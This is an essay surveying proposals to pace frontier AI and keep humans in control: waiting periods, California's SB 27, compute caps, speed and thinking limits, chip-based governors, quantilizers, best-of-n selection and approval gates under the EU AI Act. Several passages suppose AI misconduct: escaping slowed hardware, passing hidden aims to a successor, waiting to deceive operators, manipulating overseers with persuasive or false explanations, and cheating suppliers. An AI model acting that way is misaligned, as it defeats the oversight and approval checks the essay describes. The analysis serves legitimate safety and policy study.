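In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. Others want a much longer wait. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests six months as a stopgap,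 and in August the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI research might speed up as AI takes it over. Lifland used it to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals on two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

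| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

During the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock give this as the reason the delays are not longer.

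Anthropic also postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company moved the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

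Anthropic's six-week postponement of the run does little to slow AI, though it may well set the company back somewhat against its competitors. In the AI Futures Project's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, so its researchers could keep improving the methods for the run.

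These estimates depend on some generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei proposes it for models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are also medians of wide distributions. Because Gould and Bostock used the same underlying model, their result does not independently support Lifland's.

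A single assumption about how research works can change the forecast more than any of these delays. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI improves steadily at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI learns more slowly to tell whether a good test result will translate into real usefulness. This moved the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is at least four times the delay a 60- to 90-day wait would cause. If progress really is that slow, a waiting period would probably delay automation by less, because a new AI model would have less of an advantage over the one it replaced. The forecasting model is more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

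### Bills in California and Congress

On 7 December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in the California legislature. It includes a research compute cap and a waiting period, starting on 1 April 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 9 December 2026) describes its provisions.

The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using that model to automate frontier research. During the wait, they could still train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security.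 The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the wait, so it is not possible to estimate how much it would slow AI development.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety. Developers would have to report on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power, and survey their employees about how much AI helps them. Independent verification of those reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. The state's Attorney General could seek court orders and, for each violation, daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue (also left blank), whichever was greater.

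Lifland and colleagues support the bill and hope that, "quite optimistically", it might gain about a year. They also advised the Secure AI Project, one of its co-sponsors. Their main concern is that companies could get around it by doing research with models below the 10^25 threshold. Mowshowitz, who reads AI bills line by line, also endorses it in *RTFB* (2026). He says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared that the government would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks that AI capable of improving itself could be less than a year away.

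US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act followed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to tackle pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. The bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

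The draft, whose only Republican backer is Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill at once. Most of the *Analyzing SB 27* team expect AI to match the best human AI researchers later in 2027, and one expects it in May. If they are right, most of the bill's limits would start after AI had taken over AI research.

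### Fixed limits or a demonstration of safety

Amodei supports a waiting period but is less keen on research compute caps. According to Lifland, he would rather block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover calls the general approach safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is a developer's argument that a system will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the developer would have to stop until it addressed their concerns.

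In August the AI Futures Project itself thought that rules based on assessed risk would be ideal if governments could run them well. A constant cap causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak, whereas a risk-based rule would slow development later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are more useful for safety research. It would also reward precautions that make no difference under a cap. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor could withdraw the model and fix the problem, instead of carrying on with it more slowly.

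The group illustrated such a rule with a limit of about 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together run a risk of about 42% over 18 months. The August proposal gave 75% as an example of the risk at full speed, and suggested that regulation might lower it to about 40% without letting China overtake. It conceded that even 1% a month was enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

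By late November the group's advice had changed. Westover argues that no one knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows where the edge is.

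Westover adds that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, because someone could steal the model or the methods for making it. Companies might also avoid tests that would reveal problems if a bad result could stop their work. He argues that slowing down now, unlike promising to stop later, shows other companies and governments that a company is serious.

Amodei and Westover disagree less than their labels imply. Amodei's waiting period is a fixed limit, and Westover wants risk assessments to inform the pace once the science behind them is reliable. Until then Westover has the better argument, since auditors can count chips and check the date on a model but cannot yet verify its aims. Fixed limits also leave less room for favouritism. But they slow a careful company as much as a reckless one, and give neither a reason to choose a safer design.

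### What the time is for

Amodei wants developers to spend the time gained by slowing down on alignment. He argues that current models, unlike those of 2023, are powerful enough for developers to learn from them what can go wrong and how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would gain far less time than that. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months.

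Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project say that the year gained from their 15% cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use that time to set up something more durable, such as the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. Westover also wants companies to secure their systems against attacks by states. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

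Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, a few extra months would mostly postpone the danger.

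The benefit of slowing down also depends on how much safety research gets done in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in simulations that started with a high risk at full speed, and from 25% to 14% in those that started with a lower one. Also cutting capability research, within the model's limits on delay and lost customer service, lowered the chance by less than one more percentage point. Gan assumed the starting probabilities, but the comparison suggests that a modest slowdown may add little to what extra safety research could achieve alone.

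## The case for limiting how fast and how much a system thinks

A thinking limit applies every time a finished model runs, whereas caps and pacing affect which models exist and when. The limit can restrict how fast the system thinks or how much it thinks before it answers.

Suppose the accounts agent writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it proposes a payment schedule. At 100 tokens a second, that takes 100 seconds. With a speed limit of 10 tokens a second, the agent would produce the same schedule in about 17 minutes. With a limit of 1,000 tokens in total and no speed limit, it would answer in ten seconds, probably with a worse schedule.

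People who favour a speed limit worry that overseers will lose track of a fast system. Those who would limit the amount of thinking worry that a system that searches hard enough might find ways to satisfy a badly written goal that its designers didn't intend.

### The slow chief executive

In his 2025 essay *Control Inversion*, Aguirre makes the argument about speed by imagining a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff get through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If she takes an hour to answer a question, they wait more than a working week. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that her well-meaning staff then find ways to work around her and gradually take over her decisions so that the company can run at its own pace. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

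The argument doesn't depend on the staff in this story having bad aims, so it applies even to an aligned system. Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Most of these take time. If the finance director needs ten minutes to notice a mistake, the accounts agent will have sent 600 payments by then at one a second, but only ten at one a minute.

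A limit on the number of payments would have the same effect without slowing the agent's thinking. The reason to slow the thinking as well is that a fast system could do months of planning between inspections. This matters most in digital work, because in a laboratory the time experiments take limits how fast even a perfect thinker can progress, as Luuk found in simulations.

Aguirre also expects a superintelligence to think in deeper and more complex ways than people can. Even a chief executive who ran at the same speed as her company might not understand what it was doing.

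### Putting a speed limit in the chips

Keep the Future Human proposes a legal limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast an AI system runs, alongside its ceiling on total computation. Developers would have to report any system faster than 10^18 FLOP/s, which takes roughly 1,000 H100 chips. The limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running one system.

A rule like this has to define what counts as one system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* calculate a rate by dividing the computation used to produce the next output by the time since the last one. The computation includes every digital step that could have changed the output, even steps in other models. If a thousand copies of the accounts agent read each other's notes, their computing would be counted together, while copies at unrelated companies would each have their own limit.

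Aguirre wants the chips to enforce the limit. Many phones already contain security hardware that blocks unapproved software. An AI chip can also sign messages with a secret cryptographic key stored on it, to prove that they came from that chip. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. That would limit the size of a cluster and therefore its speed.

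The governor could also license computation in small amounts. When the chips had used up their allowance, they would stop until they received a new signed permission. A fixed allowance per hour would work as a speed limit, and withholding the next allowance would turn the system off. The scheme could require signatures from several governors, so that no single company or government controlled it. Aguirre says that existing chips have the hardware for a first version, but that a robust one would need new generations of chips.

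His limit is far too high to keep a system at human speed. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses a trillion weights could write about 50 million tokens a second at 10^20 FLOP/s. The limit is also a thousand times the upper estimate for the human brain that Trazzi and Yampolskiy used. It could stop a runaway system from using ever more computing power, but it would not let anyone follow the system's thinking.

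Like the ceiling on training compute, the speed limit would become less restrictive as software improved. Regulators could lower it to compensate, but hardware is also getting cheaper, so the rule would gradually cover smaller clusters and perhaps single chips. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

### How many readers one model needs

The limit has to be far lower if people are to read a system's reasoning as it appears. A person reads about 250 words a minute, or 5.5 tokens a second. It would therefore take about 18 readers to keep up with a model that writes 100 tokens a second, and about 18,000 to keep up with a thousand copies of it.

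A company could comply with a limit of 5.5 tokens a second and still produce as much text as before by running about 18 slow copies in place of each fast one. It would need the same number of readers. A limit on the speed of each copy therefore fails without a limit on the number of copies or on the total tokens per reader.

The speed of a single copy still matters for work that cannot be divided. If each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the one before, running more copies doesn't finish it sooner. A chain of a million tokens takes less than three hours at 100 tokens a second, but more than two days at human reading speed.

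A slow copy can also work around the clock. At 5.5 tokens a second, it would write more than 170 million tokens in a year, and three people would have to work eight-hour shifts to keep up with it. They could probably check far fewer of its actions properly than they could follow.

### Leong's slowed superintelligence

Leong's *Slowed ASI* proposes a much more severe speed limit. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Leong starts from Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and treats total intelligence as a product:

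total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If people raised the quality of a system's thinking and lowered its speed at least as much, the total would not grow. Leong imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People would have plenty of time to examine the plant's work and intervene.

Leong would slow the AI down by running it on unusual hardware, such as computers that calculate with DNA, enzymes or other chemical reactions, because no one could speed these up beyond a physical limit. A commenter objected that it would be easier to slow down an ordinary computer. Leong agreed that this would be a good way to test the idea, but he worried that better software might let even an old computer think faster than a person, and that an AI on a deliberately slowed machine could more easily escape to a faster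 one.

The formula assumes that speed can make up for quality. A mind with a hundred times a person's quality and a hundredth of their speed would have the same total intelligence, but the person might still be unable to follow a single step of its reasoning. Leong mentions the common argument that chimpanzees would not discover relativity in a million years, and accepts that if the gap in quality is large enough, there may be no slowdown that would help.

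His plan has another weakness. He suggests training the system on fast hardware and moving it to slow hardware later, so a fast version would exist before the protection was in place.

Leong tested part of the idea in 2024 in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*. He used StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Software turned the state of the game into text, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasoned about it and chose actions while the game kept running. GPT-3.5 took 6.15 seconds per decision on average. Leong then added delays without changing the model, and played ten games at each setting against the game's easiest built-in opponent.

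| Added delay | Time per decision | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 of 10 |

GPT-3.5 kept making sensible decisions as it lost. In one game it recognised an attack on its base and ordered more defences, but the orders came too late. The experiment shows that delay alone can make a competent system lose to a crude but fast program.

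This experiment doesn't show that a slower overseer can supervise a smarter system. The opponent only had to win the game, whereas an overseer has to understand what the system is doing and judge whether it is safe. Ten games are too few to say where GPT-3.5's performance collapsed. Nobody had trained the model to play slowly either, and a player used to long delays might rely on automatic defences and do much better.

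Slowness is also a bigger handicap in StarCraft II than it would be in most plots by an AI against its operators, since a system that wanted to deceive them could wait for a convenient moment. Leong himself rejects the idea that people could control a superintelligence just by running it on slower computers, because with enough time it would find a way out. He hopes instead that the slowdown would let weaker but faster AI systems supervise it, but he had not yet tested this.

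### Agents in games that do not wait

Researchers have since tested newer models in the same way. According to *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025), many simulators pause while a language model thinks, which makes slow planners look better than they are. The paper's own simulator advances by the number of frames that would have passed during that time. At 30 frames a second, an agent that thinks for three seconds acts 90 frames later.

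*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that moved forward after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent had finished thinking. When the researchers cut the time for each step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent was often carrying out a plan for a situation that no longer existed.

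An agent that reacted quickly coped with the faster clock, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. Wen and colleagues then ran two models at once, one that planned continuously and another that read the unfinished plan and chose each move in time. The pair still scored 0.58 at the fastest setting and 0.50 in the hardest games.

A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one if it responds too slowly. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a weaker model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of six types of game when the game paused for it. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough to do well, since no model tested averaged more than 16.62.

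They then used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote short rules for Jev, such as releasing the jump button before trying to jump again in the Mario game. After two rounds of this, Jev's average score rose to 24.19, although GPT-6.1-sol took no part in the games. The same rules also raised the average scores of three other models.

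This result is a problem for proposals to control a capable system by slowing it. GPT-6.1-sol played very badly live, but it could still plan beforehand and leave the playing to a faster system. A system can also prepare on its own. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) reports that models replied sooner, with no loss of quality, when they used the pauses in a conversation to think ahead. A speed limit on the strongest model would therefore do little unless it also covered the faster systems that carry out its instructions.

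Slowness also hurts performance in some legitimate work. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that agents in a fighting game won more often as their developers made them faster, until the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in finance, notes that high-frequency traders must decide within microseconds, so a quick decision can be worth more than a slightly better one. It describes designs in which a fast system handles routine trades and passes difficult ones to a slower system. The accounts agent has less need for speed, since an invoice is usually due in weeks.

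### Limiting how hard a system searches

The simplest way to limit how much a model thinks is to cut it off after a fixed number of tokens, but this can work badly. When Wen and colleagues tried it with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, R1 scored 0.01, while a related model that doesn't write long reasoning scored 0.39. R1 had usually not settled on an action when it was cut off. An operator who wants brief thinking may do better to choose a model designed for it.

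A token limit also doesn't indicate how dangerous the resulting answer may be. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on search that does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't mention market crashes, and causing one would make the most money, a system that always picks the highest-scoring action will cause a crash.

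Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same position, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one at random according to the original weights. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it comes to always pick the best action available.

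Suppose that, judging by what past bookkeepers have done, there are 10,000 equally likely ways to schedule a month's payments, and ten of them cheat a supplier. A schedule picked at random from this trusted distribution has a 0.1% chance of cheating. The accounts agent ranks the schedules by how much money they save and picks at random from the top 1%, or 100 schedules. Cheating saves money, so in the worst case all ten dishonest schedules are among those 100, and the agent has a 10% chance of cheating. An agent that always took the cheapest schedule could cheat every time.

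The general rule follows from the same arithmetic. By keeping only a fraction q of the distribution, the quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times more likely than before. If no harm counts as less than zero, its expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

With q = 0.01 and a base harm of 0.001, the limit on harm is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This limit holds even if nobody lists the possible harms or checks the system's goal. MIRI adds that no other method with the same guarantee on harm serves the goal better.

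But the guarantee weakens as the search becomes more useful. At q = 0.1, the expected harm in this example is at most 0.01. At q = 0.001, it is at most 1, which is no guarantee if the harm is a probability. A developer who wants much better performance than the trusted distribution provides needs a very small q, and so loses most of the protection.

Repeated decisions weaken it further. If the agent makes three choices in a row with q = 0.01 each time, a particular three-step plan can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) more likely than under the trusted distribution. If the agent ranks whole plans and chooses only once, the factor stays at 100. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they repeatedly face the same sort of decision. An accounts agent may go through thousands of steps in a month.

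The method also depends on how sensible the trusted distribution is. An old objection to systems that aim for "good enough" is that they might build another system that aims for the best. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation were very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That was a fair assumption about office workers in 2015, but many of them now give work to AI agents every day, so a distribution based on their behavior would make delegation quite likely.

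### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can apply a similar limit to a language model with a common method called best-of-n. The model writes n separate answers, a scoring program rates them, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. *BOND* (2024) proves that this makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be if the model answered once. This holds because the software can only return an answer the model has written, and n attempts give at most n times the chance of writing it.

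The limit on expected harm is therefore the same as the quantilizer's, with n in place of 1/q. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and the software chooses from 100, the chance of a harmful result is at most 10%. In the worst case, the scoring program always ranks harmful answers highest, so the software returns one whenever at least one of the 100 is harmful, which happens 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it happens 63% of the time.

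The method protects much better against very rare harms. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit, an answer that scores well without doing the task properly, depends on how often the model produces one and how many answers it writes. If the model produces an exploit once in a million answers, choosing from 100 answers will turn one up about once in 10,000 tries.

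Generating more answers can also make the result worse on average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows mathematically that as the number of answers, n, grows, the quality of the chosen answer depends more and more on the few answers that the scoring program rates highest. With n = 100, there is a 63% chance that the chosen answer comes from the top 1%, by score, of what the model might write. If the scoring program overrates answers most often at the top of its range, a developer has a practical reason to stop at a moderate n, apart from any worry about catastrophe.

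Taylor's trusted distribution could come from people, whereas best-of-n draws on the model's own output. A model with bad aims might give harmful answers half the time when it detected an opportunity, and then even n = 1 would offer no protection. A reasoning model may also compare dozens of plans before it writes a single answer, so a limit on n would need a limit on reasoning tokens as well.

### Whether anyone can read the thinking

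A speed limit gives people more time to read a model's reasoning, but the extra time only helps if the model writes its reasoning down. Until recently, developers could expect a language model to write out much of its working when it solved a hard problem. Researchers reported in 2026 that leading models increasingly solve such problems without any written reasoning.

Suppose the accounts agent works out internally that it can pay small suppliers late, and then writes only the new payment dates. If it wrote at 5.5 tokens a second, the finance director could read every date as it appeared and still not know why the agent had chosen it. She would have more time to stop the payments, but she would have to work out for herself that something was wrong with them.

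A limit on the amount of thinking has a related problem. Operators can count the tokens a model writes, but this underestimates how much it thinks if much of the thinking happens before each token appears. A limit on FLOP would include that hidden computation but would not reveal what it was about.

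## The case for requiring human approval

An approval gate lets a person judge the action an AI system proposes without having to read the system's reasoning. Advocates argue that a system can hurt people only by affecting something outside its own computer, through a channel such as a payment system or an email account. An accounts agent might think of ways to cheat suppliers, but the suppliers lose nothing until it interferes with their payments. If a person has to authorise every action that matters, they argue, the system can be as intelligent as its developers can make it.

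Luuk takes it as an axiom that an agent unable to act on the world or communicate has a negligible effect on it, however much it knows. He adds that great control is dangerous even without great intelligence. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm, because they controlled its budgets, officials and police.

Requiring approval also preserves more of AI's usefulness than the other limits do. An agent could plan the reorganisation of a company's subsidiaries and leave the directors to decide whether to go ahead, whereas a capability cap would rule out an agent able to do that work. Aguirre proposes something similar in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* for the AI tools he would still allow. He says that people should keep the key decisions, and that any system acting on its own should come with a guarantee limiting what it can do.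 The guarantee would consist of a probability of failure and a reason to believe the figure, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a demanding approval gate in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He worried that even if alignment goes well, AI systems that outperform people at almost every job could run companies much faster than human managers. Owners would then have a strong incentive to hand decisions over to the AI, and armies and governments might do the same.

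Schulman suggested that developers build their systems to ask a person before taking any consequential action, such as making a large enough transaction or doing something that significantly affects someone, like firing them. He called this a leash, but admitted that the word is slightly wrong because the model itself enforces the limit.

Before approving an action, the person would have to understand why the system proposed it and what its benefits and drawbacks were, rather than just click "OK". The system might need to teach them some background first, and could even quiz them. For example, if the accounts agent proposed closing a subsidiary to save tax, it might explain the plan to the finance director and then ask her how much the company would owe if the tax authority rejected it.

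A quiz would catch a director who hadn't read the explanation. But because the agent writes both the explanation and the questions, a director given a false explanation could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the plan.

Schulman thought that developers could start on this immediately, using existing alignment methods. It would already be useful for security, because an assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another website can protect its user from phishing, in which criminals pose as someone trustworthy.

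He also described the idea as deeply flawed. One problem is delay, which would create pressure to remove the leash. Suppose the accounts agent needs approval twenty times a day, and each explanation and quiz takes 15 minutes. The director would spend five hours a day on approvals. Clicking a button after ten seconds' thought would take her less than four minutes a day, so the company would have an obvious reason to drop the quiz.

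Schulman considered regulation a more serious problem. Once governments could decide which actions need a person, workers in every occupation might press them to stop AI from doing their jobs. He gave the example of New York's subway trains, which he said still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. Such rules could remove many of the benefits of AI. The objection applies mainly to approval required by law. A company that sets its own rules can drop an approval requirement whenever it likes, including one that is necessary.

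### Approval as the system's aim

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave approval a different role in a 2014 proposal. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Suppose the accounts agent receives a $40,000 invoice from a new supplier. With Schulman's leash, it stops, explains the invoice to the finance director and waits for her decision. An approval-directed agent might predict that she would rate paying the invoice 0.9 out of 1 and holding it 0.6, and so pay it. She might never hear about the invoice, and nothing would stop the payment if the prediction was wrong.

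Christiano's proposal is motivation selection in Bostrom's scheme because it makes approval the agent's aim. An approval gate, by contrast, blocks unapproved actions whatever the agent's aims are. Developers could combine the two by building an approval-directed agent and still making it stop for human approval before large payments.

Christiano preferred approval to an ordinary goal mainly because he expected it to be easier to specify and more forgiving of mistakes. The overseer only has to judge the agent's actions, rather than write down a goal that remains safe however hard the agent pursues it. If she didn't care enough to rate the actions carefully, he expected the agent to become half-hearted rather than hostile, and she could then correct it.

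The agent's decisions would also be no better than its overseer's judgement, since it takes an action only if the action looks good to both of them. It might find a brilliant way to reorganise the company and then reject it because the director wouldn't see its value. Christiano hoped to improve the overseer and the agent together, a little at a time.

The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad a disaster would be, or the agent will take small risks of one. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent expects the overseer to know whether the bridge will hold. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses.

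Critics of the idea argued that an agent that searches widely enough for highly rated actions may find some that win approval by manipulating the overseer. Rating small individual steps instead of whole plans gives it less room to do this. Requiring a human's permission before the agent acts has a similar weakness, because the agent then has a reason to write a persuasive request.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

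Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirement would probably cover an agent that decides who gets a loan, but not one that does bookkeeping.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

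The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

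Even then, most of Article 14 will not require approval in advance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a gate, where the process cannot produce a result without a person, and a switch, which lets a person intervene in a process that would otherwise carry on. A finance director is a gate if the bank holds a payment until she signs, and a switch if it pays at five o'clock unless she objects. If she falls ill that afternoon, the gate leaves an honest supplier waiting, while the switch lets a fraudulent payment through.

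Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a person who is prepared and able to correct the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly interprets it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign trained staff with enough authority to override it. Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Lawyers widely interpret Article 22 as requiring a person to take part in the decision itself.

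Article 14 requires human approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses.

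*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that Article 14 requires more for AI agents. Operators would have to decide case by case what oversight each action needs, and ensure that the right person exercises informed judgement before any consequential action. The article's general wording doesn't specify this, so Baum and Laux's interpretation fits the text better. The difference may be small in practice when an action is irreversible. The power to override a payment is of little use after the money has gone, so a company that wanted effective oversight of large payments would need to require approval before they are made anyway.

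*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that Article 14 suits agents at all. It objects that the law assumes overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and someone can halt or reverse its actions. An approval gate avoids part of this problem because the agent waits while the person catches up.

### Luuk's model of gates

Luuk gives a quantitative argument for gates. He describes an agent's effect on the world, which he calls its competence, with a simple formula:

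competence = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second the use of existing know-how, and the third the harm an agent can do just by having power. If C is zero, the total is zero.

The formula can also be written as C × (IK + K + 1). Halving an agent's control therefore halves its effect. Removing all intelligence from an agent with complete knowledge reduces the effect by only a third, because the part in brackets falls from 3 to 2. These proportions come from Luuk's choice of formula, which he describes as an accounting device and not a calibrated law. The formula therefore expresses his case for gates but is not evidence for it.

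His evidence comes from a model of how quickly an agent finds things that work. The agent chooses from a pool of options, of which a share r is productive. Its selection skill, b, is the probability that it goes straight to the best productive option. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that any one choice is productive is therefore:

b + (1 − b)r

The average number of tries needed is one divided by this chance. An agent with skill b1 is therefore faster than an agent with skill b2 by a factor of:

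speedup = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

If a strong agent has a skill of 0.9, an ordinary one has a skill of 0.1, and a tenth of the options are productive, the strong agent succeeds on 91% of its tries and the ordinary one on 19%. That makes the strong agent about 4.8 times as fast. If every option were productive, skill would make no difference. As problems get harder and productive options become very rare, random choices almost never succeed, and the speedup approaches its maximum of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

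Luuk then simulated agents testing 100 real hypotheses mixed with 900 useless ones. Ten of the real ones were confirmed at the start, and some of the others became available only after an agent had confirmed the hypotheses they depended on. A test took one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting, where it represented something like a laboratory experiment. In some runs, Luuk put gates on ten hypotheses that many others depended on, and each gate took 20 units to pass in the digital setting and 500 in the physical one. The figures below are the average times to make every available gain, over 100 runs.

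| Setting | Ordinary agent | Strong agent | Strong agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

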